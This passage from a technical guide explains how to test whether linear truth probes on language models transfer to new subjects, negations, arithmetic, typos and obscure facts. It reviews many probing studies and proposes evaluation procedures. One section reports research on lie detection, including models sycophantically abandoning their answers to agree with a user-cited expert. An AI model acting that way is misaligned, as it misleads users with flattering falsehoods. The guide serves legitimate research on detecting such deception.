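4. Apply the rules to the part set aside. Drop any group that has enough questions there but whose gap disappears or changes direction.
5. Write fresh questions for each remaining group, with matched questions from outside it for comparison.
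6. Choose the smallest gap worth reporting, then run a permutation test for each group on the fresh questions and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.
7. Report the gap on the fresh questions, not the one that drew attention to the group. If a group fails the test, state how large a gap the test could reliably have detected.

Repantis and colleagues give a formula that helps with step 5. Let b be the error rate outside the group, g the true gap, c the smallest gap worth reporting, and π the share of the fresh questions that belong to the group. For an 80% chance that the observed gap is at least c, the total number of questions should be about

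0.71 / (g − c)² × [(b + g)(1 − b − g)/π + b(1 − b)/(1 − π)]

Suppose the model gets 4% of ordinary claims wrong and 24% of claims in the suspected group, and the evaluator wants to report gaps of at least 10 points. If the group makes up 3% of the fresh claims, as in a random sample, the formula gives about 430 claims. If it makes up half, the formula gives about 31. The approximation is poor for such small numbers and doesn't allow for the significance test in step 6, so the evaluator should write considerably more than 31, though even 100 would be far fewer than a random sample requires.

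## Testing a truth probe on subjects and sentence forms it was not trained on

Nobody can train a truth probe on every kind of claim it will be used to classify. A probe trained on statements about cities may later be applied to negated sentences, sums or claims about chemistry. A high score on new statements about cities is weak evidence that the probe will work on these, because it may have learned a feature that correlates with truth only in the kind of statement it was trained on.

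### Building a probe

A linear probe turns a statement's activations into a probability that the statement is true. To build one, a researcher labels about equal numbers of true and false statements, chooses a layer and a position in the text, and finds a direction in the activations there that separates the true statements from the false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements held back from training.

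In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used fixed templates for their statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that little except truth varied within a set. To choose which token position to probe, they ran LLaMA-2-13B on two prompts, one asking it to judge whether Chicago is in Canada and the other whether Toronto is. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and position at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". Copying had a large effect at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the whole prompt. They chose the end of the statement because the activations there probably summarise the whole sentence.

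There are two common methods for finding the direction. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the probe's probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible. The difference of means is simpler:

w = (average activations of true statements) − (average activations of false statements)

Logistic regression tilts the direction to avoid other features that would disturb the scores, which helps on statements like those in training. In the larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested, logistic regression and the difference of means transferred to new kinds of statement about equally well, but the difference of means found directions with more influence on the model's own answers. They shifted the activations of false statements along directions learned from city statements. LLaMA-2-13B's answers moved 77% of the way to those it gave for true statements when the direction came from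 the difference of means, and 13% of the way when it came from logistic regression.

### Reading a transfer table

A transfer table gives the results of training a probe on each group and testing it on every group. Here is an invented example for one layer of one model, with AUROC in each cell:

| Trained on | Tested on plain statements | Tested on negated statements | Tested on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
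| Plain statements | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Negated statements | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Sums | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The diagonal shows how well each probe does on new statements from its own group. The score of 0.06 on negated statements means that the probe trained on plain statements relies on something whose link with truth reverses under negation. The 0.54 on sums has a different explanation, because even a probe trained on sums reaches only 0.62. Either the model often fails to compute the answers, or no single direction at this layer separates right sums from wrong ones.

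The table need not be symmetric. Here the probe trained on sums works fairly well on plain statements, but the reverse is not true.

### Negation and the two-direction account

Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's early classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark offered the explanation that a probe might detect how closely two words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false.

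A truth probe might be detecting how probable the text is rather than whether it is true. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for city statements but −0.63 for their negations. Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation by training a probe to tell likely from unlikely text. It did worse than chance on some sets where true statements were less probable than false ones, so probability alone could not explain how well their truth probes transferred.

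Training on statements together with their opposites also improved transfer, as did using a larger model. In a mixed training set, a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones is of little use to the probe.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a more precise account in 2024. They proposed two directions: G, which tracks truth in any statement, and P, which tracks truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. One can write a statement's activations roughly as

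average + τG + τsP

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. True affirmative statements then lie at G + P from the average, and true negated ones at G − P.

A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along G + P. If G and P are at right angles, its score for a true negated statement is the squared length of G minus the squared length of P. What happens on negated statements therefore depends on which direction is longer:

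| Length of G | Length of P | Score of a true affirmative statement | Score of a true negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

False statements get the same scores with the opposite sign. On negated statements, the probe therefore confuses true with false in the first row, can't distinguish them in the second, and classifies them correctly in the third. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels P and leaves G, which works in all three rows.

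Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this idea and trained it on simple statements. It was about 94% accurate in 52 scenarios in which a model lied after receiving some context. In an earlier version of the results, published with a summary of *Truth is Universal*, their classifier was 95% accurate and ordinary logistic regression was 79% accurate.

In the discussion of that summary, a reader asked whether G might itself be a mixture of features that would no longer occur together in other text, such as French. The reply was that nobody could rule this out without testing every possible change, although G had still worked on new topics, new types of statement and different punctuation.

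Poulis and colleagues later found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, G explained more and P's share was falling. These stages roughly match the three rows of the table. They also fit the opening section's finding that a probe trained on city facts had an AUROC near 0 on negations in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

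A single direction may sometimes be enough to separate true statements from false ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that adding more dimensions did not improve this separation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, for statements about facts the model knew. The single direction had an AUROC of 0.795 on CounterFact, a set of varied factual claims.

### Logical forms and question answering

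Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that failures on negation come more from the model than from the probe. For each of six topics, such as animals and chemical symbols, they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

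But any AUROC above 0.5 counted as successful transfer, so a probe at 0.55 passed along with one at 0.99. The choice of layer may also have affected the results. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found G and P equally strong. A later layer might have given better transfer in these two models.

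Probes trained on single statements also transferred, by the same standard, to pairs joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, though they did worse with "or" on three of the six topics. To check that the probes were not creating the pattern themselves, Bao and colleagues trained them on a copy of the model with random weights. The AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

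They next tested the probes on question answering, including exam questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. They conclude that the probes carried over, while Poulis and colleagues describe the transfer to these tests as weaker than the transfer to new logical forms. Results from a practical use of the probe support the more cautious reading. Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions 20 times each, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. A probe trained on simple statements accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of the accepted ones were correct. Out of 1,000 answers, that means:

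| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 514 | 39 | 553 |
| Wrong answers | 289 | 158 | 447 |

The probe kept 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold would remove more of both.

On MMLU, probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. The diagonal of a transfer table, which shows the scores of probes trained and tested on the same dataset, is therefore a reference point and not an upper limit. Clean training statements can be more useful than messy ones even if they are about a different subject from the test questions.

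### Training on many datasets

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more varied training data would help a truth probe work on unfamiliar datasets. A probe trained on LLaMA-2-7B-chat's activations for TruthfulQA alone was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers then trained a probe on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. The eight test datasets came from three other kinds: answering short questions, summarising and completing sentences.

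| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The variety of the training data mattered much more than the quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, which requires no probe, gave 64.8%, so the probe's result of about 70% is a modest improvement.

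Accuracy also varied widely around the average. Trained on 41 datasets from other tasks, the logistic regression probe was 62% accurate on CoPA, a test of cause and effect, and 81% accurate on one set of news summaries, with its other results in between. On CoPA, using the probability that the model gave to each answer was 72.5% accurate.

For the last row of the table, Liu and colleagues included the test dataset in training, which made a large difference for some datasets. On XSum, another set of news summaries, the logistic regression probe was 64% accurate after training on other tasks, 66% after they added the other summary datasets, and 90% after they added XSum itself. An evaluator who saw only the 90% would greatly overestimate the probe's accuracy on an unfamiliar set of summaries.

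### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Long lists and sums require a model to work something out before it can judge a statement. To test this, Poulis and colleagues built a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. The factual ones all concern the locations of cities, so the model needs the same knowledge for each:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Two facts | A single sentence stating that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany |
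| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |

At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on single facts transferred well to negated facts, pairs of facts, and counting tasks with two cities, which a model can solve by checking each city. They transferred poorly to longer lists. A probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on new lists of five, so some direction there did partly separate true from false. When probes were trained and tested on lists of the same length, AUROC fell from nearly 1.0 to about 0.8 as the lists grew, and most of that drop came between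 two cities and three.

Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes trained on sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on the simple factual tasks but did much worse on sums with two operations. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of difficulty and length. The four models they tested have 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may handle longer lists and sums better.

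Changing the prompt can make a probe fail even if the statements stay the same. Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found with this prompt were almost at right angles to the original ones, and the AUROC of the original probes on the new activations fell sharply at some layers. But training and testing with the question in place improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on sums with one operation averaged 1.0 on simple facts, up from 0.96. An evaluator should therefore test a probe with the exact prompt that the finished system will use.

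### Five types of truth and two types of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied what makes a statement true, using examples from definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethics. Each type has about 1,200 examples, except ethics, which has 4,000. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any of the five types transferred well to the others. A probe trained on definitions, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

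The false claims in these data are altered versions of true ones, and many of the alterations just add "not". A probe could therefore do well partly by treating "not" as a sign of falsehood. Ying and colleagues used several kinds of alteration to reduce this risk, but a separate test on true statements containing "not" would check for it more directly.

Ying and colleagues also tested two types of lie. In sycophantic lying, a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They first asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question after a short biography of an expert who stated a preferred answer. Llama switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases. The researchers paired each of these lies with an honest reply to the same question and biography, but with the expert preferring Llama's original answer.

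For the second type, expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both types of lie. On the second type, this means that the probes tracked neither literal truth nor broken expectations. Every true statement there is labeled a lie, so a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0, while a perfect detector of broken expectations would score 1.

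Post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, seems to cause part of the problem with sycophancy. Probes trained on the other types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama's 70- and 8-billion-parameter models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. (These figures come from a slightly different probe setting than the 0.55.) Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly. A good result on a base model may therefore not hold for the chatbot built from it.

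When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the groups, it did well on every group, including both types of lie. But they used cross-validation on the pooled data, so every training set included examples of sycophantic lying. The result does not show how the probe would do on a type of lie that was not in its training data.

### Predicting transfer from the probes' directions

The usual measure of how similar two probes are is the cosine of the angle between their weights. It explained only 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of training and test groups (R² = 0.56). Ying and colleagues replaced it with a reweighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

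similarity = wₐᵀΣwᵦ / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × wᵦᵀΣwᵦ)

Here wₐ is the weight vector of the probe trained elsewhere, wᵦ is the weight vector of a probe trained on the test group, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure had an R² of 0.98.

The reweighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. Suppose the activations have only two numbers, with variances of 100 and 0.01 and no correlation between them, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The second number hardly varies, so giving it opposite weights barely changes the scores. The reweighted similarity is therefore 0.998, even though the weights point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine of −0.8. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation lies in fewer than 200 of them, so the ordinary cosine mostly reflects differences that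 barely affect the scores.

The measure explains why some probes transfer, but it can't replace a transfer test, because it requires a probe trained on the test group. Training that probe takes labelled statements from the group, and anyone who has those can calculate the AUROC directly.

### What these results prove about a general truth direction

Failed transfer doesn't imply that a model has no general truth direction, although some researchers treat it as evidence of that. In the first row of the table for G and P, a probe trained only on affirmative statements gets the negated ones backwards, even though a direction that works for both exists. Nothing in the probe's training data favored that direction.

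Training a probe on several groups together can show that one direction separates true from false statements in all of them, but the probe may still fail on a new group. Suppose truth changes only the first activation in group A, only the second in group B and only the third in group C, while the other activations stay constant. A probe trained on A has weights (1, 0, 0) and an AUROC of 0.5 on B. A probe trained on both A and B can have weights (1, 1, 0) and be perfect on both, even though no single activation tracks truth in both groups. Its AUROC on C is still 0.5.

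Real models seem to lie somewhere between this case and a single shared direction. Ying and colleagues removed the information that predicts one type of truth from the activations, then retrained the probes. The probes for other types still worked on their own type, but they transferred to some groups and failed on others, which suggests that different types share some directions and not others. The researchers also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones. When they shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along directions specific to one type, most of these shifts made the model favour correct answers on SimpleQA Verified slightly more, while shifting along the general direction made it favour them less.

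The existence of a general direction matters for understanding models. But anyone using a probe needs to know whether the direction learned from its training data will also work on a group outside that data, which joint training cannot show.

### A leave-one-group-out test

A leave-one-group-out test trains a probe on every group except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each group in turn. A careful version would be:

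1. List the groups, including different subjects, sentence forms, prompts and amounts of reasoning. Rare facts, unusual wording and types of lie can each be groups too.
2. Decide how new the left-out group should be. Leaving out one set of news summaries while training on another is an easier test than leaving out all summaries.
3. Remove everything that belongs to the left-out group from the training data. If the group is negated statements, this includes negated sums and negated claims about fiction.
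4. Balance true and false statements within each training group, including among those that contain "not". Use the same number of statements from each group.
5. Choose the layer, the position, the method and the threshold using only the training groups. One way is to leave out each training group in turn and pick the settings that work best on average.
6. Test the probe once on the left-out group. Record its AUROC, and its accuracy on true and false statements separately.
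7. For comparison, train a second probe on part of the left-out group and a third on all groups together, and test both on the rest of it. Also ask the model directly whether each statement is true.
8. Repeat for every group, and publish each result along with the average.

Step 5 is to choose settings using only data from the training tasks, which is easy to get wrong. Ying and colleagues chose their layer and method by how well probes transferred among the types of truth, so their transfer results for those types may be slightly too good. They did not use the two types of lie to make that choice. Liu and colleagues followed step 5 for two of their main settings.

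The three probes in steps 6 and 7 help to explain a bad result. These AUROCs are invented:

| Trained on the group alone | Trained on all groups | Trained on all other groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | The probe carries over to this group |
| 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.58 | A good direction exists, but the other groups don't lead to it |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.08 | The probe relies on a cue that reverses in this group |
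| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 | The model doesn't know the answers, or this layer has no usable direction |

In the second and third cases, the developer can add the group to the training data, and the probe should then work on it. The low score is still useful as a warning about other groups that nobody has collected yet. In the fourth case, more training statements may not help, and the developer should try other layers or a different method.

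Passing on every left-out group is encouraging, but the number of groups limits how much this shows, however many statements each contains. If a probe passes on all eight groups, and those groups were a random sample of the kinds of claim it will meet, we can be 95% confident only that it fails on no more than about 31% of those kinds. In practice the groups are not a random sample, because researchers choose kinds of claim they have thought of and can easily label.

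## Testing a truth probe on rare facts and unusual wording

A truth probe that works on plain statements can fail when the same statements contain typos, or when equally simple statements name people who rarely appear in the model's training data. The probe may have learned the wrong direction, the model's activations may no longer separate true statements from false ones, or the model may never have learned the fact. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a single AUROC on the difficult statements isn't enough to identify the cause.

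### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliar wording

Because most training text is private, researchers often estimate how unusual a sentence is from the model's own predictions. For a text of N tokens (words or word fragments), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after seeing the earlier ones, the perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

If a model assigns the four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the sentence's perplexity is 2.8. This is the perplexity it would have if the model were choosing evenly among 2.8 options for each token. If a typo lowers one of the 0.5s to 0.01, the perplexity rises to 7.5.

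In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) checked this measure on OLMo, a model whose training text is public. They compared 12 versions of a set of statements, some plain and some altered. Versions with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences rarer in the training text (correlation −0.69).

### Retraining probes on altered statements

Haller and colleagues tested ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. True-False contains short statements about topics such as cities and animals. MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA contain questions, which the researchers paired with right or wrong answers. They then altered the wording by adding typos or stray punctuation, inverting the word order ("In France, the city of Paris is"), negating the statements, or machine-translating them into French and Spanish.

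They scored each version with a linear probe, a small neural network and a method called P(True). The linear probe and the network use the activations at the last token. For P(True), which needs no probe, they asked the model whether the statement was correct and used the probability of its answer as the score.

On the plain True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC fell as the alterations raised the perplexity. Haller and colleagues summarised each decline as the slope of a straight line, so a more negative number means a faster loss. These are some of the slopes for the neural network probe:

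| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

Of the 40 slopes for this probe, 38 were negative. The other two, for the Gemma models on MMLU, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. MMLU had the steepest decline in five of the ten models, including both Llama 3.1 models.

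The slopes measure the loss in AUROC relative to the rise in perplexity. If typos raise a large model's perplexity less, the same loss gives it a steeper slope, so the 70-billion-parameter model may not have lost the most AUROC.

Most tests of transfer train a probe on plain statements and apply it to unusual ones. Haller and colleagues instead trained new activation probes on each altered version and tested them on other statements with the same alteration. These probes could learn a direction suited to typos, so their lower AUROC means that the activations themselves separated true from false statements less well. Adding training data with typos might therefore not restore the original performance.

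Retrained probes, however, did as well on negated True-False statements as on plain ones, which supports the view that failures on negation come largely from what a probe learned in training. Translation, by contrast, hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUROC considerably, so an evaluator who used perplexity to screen for risky wording would miss it.

Some of the loss may have other causes. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the plain statements and kept it for the altered ones, although another layer might have worked better. A typo in a name or a bad translation can also change a statement's meaning and make its label wrong. An evaluator can check for this by asking people to judge a sample of the altered statements without seeing the originals.

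Retraining the probe, as in the leave-one-group-out test, also shows how much of the loss more training data could recover. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on plain statements and 0.75 on misspelled ones, and retraining it on misspelled statements raises the second score to 0.88. Retraining then recovers 0.13 of the 0.22 lost, and the remaining 0.09 comes from the activations, the choice of layer or the altered labels.

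### Common topics were not more robust

Haller and colleagues found that probes did not withstand the alterations better on common MMLU topics in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that they don't fail only where the model has seen little training text. Questions on US history had a low perplexity of 6.3 and a steep slope of −1.80, while those on sociology had a perplexity of 16.0 and a slope of −0.57. On questions that the model answered correctly, the AUROC started higher but declined at least as fast.

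This is evidence against treating "rare" and "fragile" as the same thing, but it has two weaknesses. The history questions were about ten times as long as the sociology ones, and longer questions often had steeper declines. Perplexity also measures how familiar the wording is, and a sentence about an unknown villager's birthplace may be easy to predict up to the name of the village. The result is therefore weak evidence about obscure facts in ordinary sentences.

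### Probes on obscure subjects

PopQA, the set of questions sorted by their subjects' Wikipedia page views, allows a more direct test. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer PopQA questions and turned the answers into claims. They trained several probes on some of these claims and tested the probes on claims that covered other subjects and came from different question templates.

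The paper's own probe, INTRA, takes a learned weighted average of the activations over all the tokens in a claim and combines the results from the middle layers. It had the highest AUROC in all five popularity groups, including subjects with at most 100 page views. The probability the model gave to a claim's text was a poor guide to its truth for the rarest subjects, but improved with popularity. Asking the model directly worked comparatively well on the rarest subjects.

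INTRA's success shows that activations can contain useful information about the truth of rare claims. But its training data included rare subjects, so the test doesn't show how well a probe trained only on famous subjects would do on rare ones.

Results on two other datasets give a less favourable picture. Cities contains simple statements that a city is in a country. Wild Hallucinations contains claims from long answers about subjects without a Wikipedia page. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, with both probes trained on PopQA, were:

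| Method | PopQA | Cities | Wild Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.795 | 0.999 | 0.563 |
| INTRA | 0.893 | 0.990 | 0.735 |
| Probability of the text | 0.782 | 0.958 | 0.700 |
| Asking the model | 0.728 | 0.986 | 0.738 |

The difference-of-means probe was almost perfect on cities and only slightly better than guessing on Wild Hallucinations. Rarity is one possible reason for the gap, but the Wild Hallucinations claims also came from longer answers and covered more kinds of fact, and a language model assigned their labels.

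*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) offers some evidence on how well a probe trained on well-known subjects works on obscure ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

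The best probe predicted the correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores, even though the questions were harder than the ones it was trained on and the model was giving wrong answers.

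"Hard" meant obscure in only four of the 12 datasets. Three concerned cities, with smaller cities counted as harder, and one concerned books, with difficulty based on the number of ratings on the website Goodreads. Three of the four reveal little about transfer:

- For population, all the easy examples had the same label, so the researchers could not train a probe on them.
- For state and provincial capitals, the probes for Bob's and Alice's answers scored almost the same (0.89 and 0.93), which left hardly any gap to recover.
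- For authors, both scored 0.64.

On the fourth, which asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the best probe recovered 92% of the gap. But a model can often guess the hemisphere from the language of a city's name, without knowing anything about the city.

Other large tests avoid obscure subjects. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. Their best probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.90, versus 0.71 for a method that compares several sampled answers. But their biographical questions were about famous people, and their legal questions were about landmark cases.

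None of these studies trained a probe on famous subjects and tested it on obscure ones while keeping the kind of fact, the wording and the source of the claims the same. There is even less evidence for subjects outside Wikipedia, such as people in parish registers, and for rare facts in languages other than English. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested INTRA on 1,131 claims in 25 languages and found an AUROC of 0.57, but most languages had too few claims for a reliable result.

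### Recognising a name and knowing the facts

A model may recognise a name without knowing much about the person or place. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) distinguished recognition from knowledge in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Brzezinka asked the models who or what each name referred to and recorded the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

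Linear probes separated famous from invented names almost perfectly. They also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.998, so they were not just detecting odd made-up names. Brzezinka then had each model answer the question about every athlete five times. The table counts a famous athlete as correct if all five answers got the main facts right:

| Model size | AUROC, famous or invented athlete | Famous athletes correct, out of 42 | AUROC, correct or incorrect famous athlete |
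|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 6 | 0.681 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 16 | 0.762 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 24 | 0.706 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 33 | 0.929 |

The smallest model recognised the famous athletes about as well as the largest, but it usually got something important wrong about them. The probes in the last column did not reliably identify those athletes. Brzezinka picked the best layer for each probe, which inflates the scores. With shuffled labels, the same selection gave scores between 0.68 and 0.82, and the probes for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models did no better than that. The 0.929 score depends on only nine athletes with incorrect answers.

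Recognition also did little to stop the models from making things up. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the four models refused twice and hedged once.

### Why a probe may read familiarity as truth

If the true statements in a probe's training data mention famous subjects more often than the false ones do, familiarity predicts the label. The probe can then learn to detect familiarity as well as truth, or instead of it. Suppose its score is

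score = τ + 2φ

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and φ is 1 for a famous subject and −1 for an obscure one. True and false statements then score 3 and 1 for famous subjects, and −1 and −3 for obscure ones. With a threshold of 0, the probe accepts every statement about a famous subject and rejects every statement about an obscure one.

Pooling can hide this failure, as it did with the geography and medicine statements. Suppose 90% of the true statements in a test are about famous subjects and 90% of the false ones are about obscure subjects. A probe that rejects every true statement about an obscure subject can still have an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.99.

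Balancing famous and obscure subjects removes this shortcut, but a probe could still use the one Marks and Tegmark suspected, which is to detect familiar pairings of words.

### A test that separates familiarity from truth

An evaluator can test for both shortcuts as follows:

1. Choose 200 famous and 200 obscure people and one kind of fact, such as the city of birth. Use the same sentence for everyone.
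2. Match the lengths of the names. In Brzezinka's data, the number of tokens in a name was enough to separate famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68.
3. Write one true and one false statement about each person. Make the false ones by swapping birthplaces within each group, so that every city appears equally often in true and false statements.
4. Train the probe on half of the famous people. Test it on the other half and on the obscure people.
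5. Calculate the AUROC within each group. Then calculate it for true statements about obscure people against false ones about famous people.
6. Retrain the probe on half of the people in each group, and repeat the test on the rest.
7. Add false statements with familiar pairings, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and matching true ones, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

The three AUROCs in step 5 point to different explanations:

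| What the probe detects | True or false, famous people | True or false, obscure people | True and obscure, or false and famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | High | High | High |
| Familiarity of the subject | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Near 0 |
| Truth, but familiarity more strongly | High | High | Near 0 |
| Truth, but only for facts the model knows | High | About 0.5 | High |

The third kind of probe ranks statements well within each group, so a separate threshold for obscure people would make it usable. No threshold would help the second kind. If a probe gives the Sydney statement a higher score than the Canberra one, it is probably detecting familiar pairings.

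If a probe has a low AUROC for obscure people, testers also need to check whether the model has stored the facts. The encoding questions of Calderon and colleagues can measure this. If the probe fails even on stored facts, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

### Claims the model knows nothing about

A probe with only two verdicts must label every claim true or false, even if the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) built a probe with a third verdict, "neither". They tested it on 16 models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. To write claims that no model could have learned, they generated names from common letter sequences, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

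The first approach added a "neither" verdict to an ordinary difference-of-means probe, for statements whose scores were unlike those of known true and false ones. On word meanings in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this probe recognised only 7% of the "neither" statements and labelled the rest true or false.

Their own method trains three linear classifiers, one each for true, false and neither:

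1. For each classifier, find the tokens that best distinguish its class from the other two. The method does not assume that the last token contains the most useful information.
2. Keep only tokens from the part that completes the claim, such as "Marbate" in the example.
3. Train the classifier again on these tokens.
4. Convert the three classifiers' scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. Give no verdict if the probabilities are too unlike those of correctly classified statements in a separate calibration set.

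This probe identified nearly all the "neither" statements about word meanings in the same Qwen model. It also transferred between subjects, though unevenly. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes trained on word meanings averaged 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines. Probes trained on cities averaged 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on word meanings.

But all the "neither" statements contain invented names, so the third classifier may detect strange names rather than missing knowledge. It often began to work well at earlier layers than the other two did, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that these layers may respond to unfamiliar combinations of tokens. A harder test would use real but obscure people with ordinary names, and claims about famous people that the model doesn't know enough to judge, such as which primary school a footballer attended.

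The "neither" label also describes the model's knowledge rather than the world, since a claim about the birthplace of a real but obscure person is still true or false. An evaluator should therefore count "neither" as an abstention and report, for each group, how often the probe gives this verdict and how accurate it is on the remaining claims.

### Combining a probe with a direct question

Direct questions can succeed on statements where a probe fails, and the reverse. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the two on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now very old models. The probes had higher average accuracy on all three datasets, but on two of them the model's own answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The researchers then combined the two probabilities:

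p = λ × p(probe) + (1 − λ) × p(model's answer)

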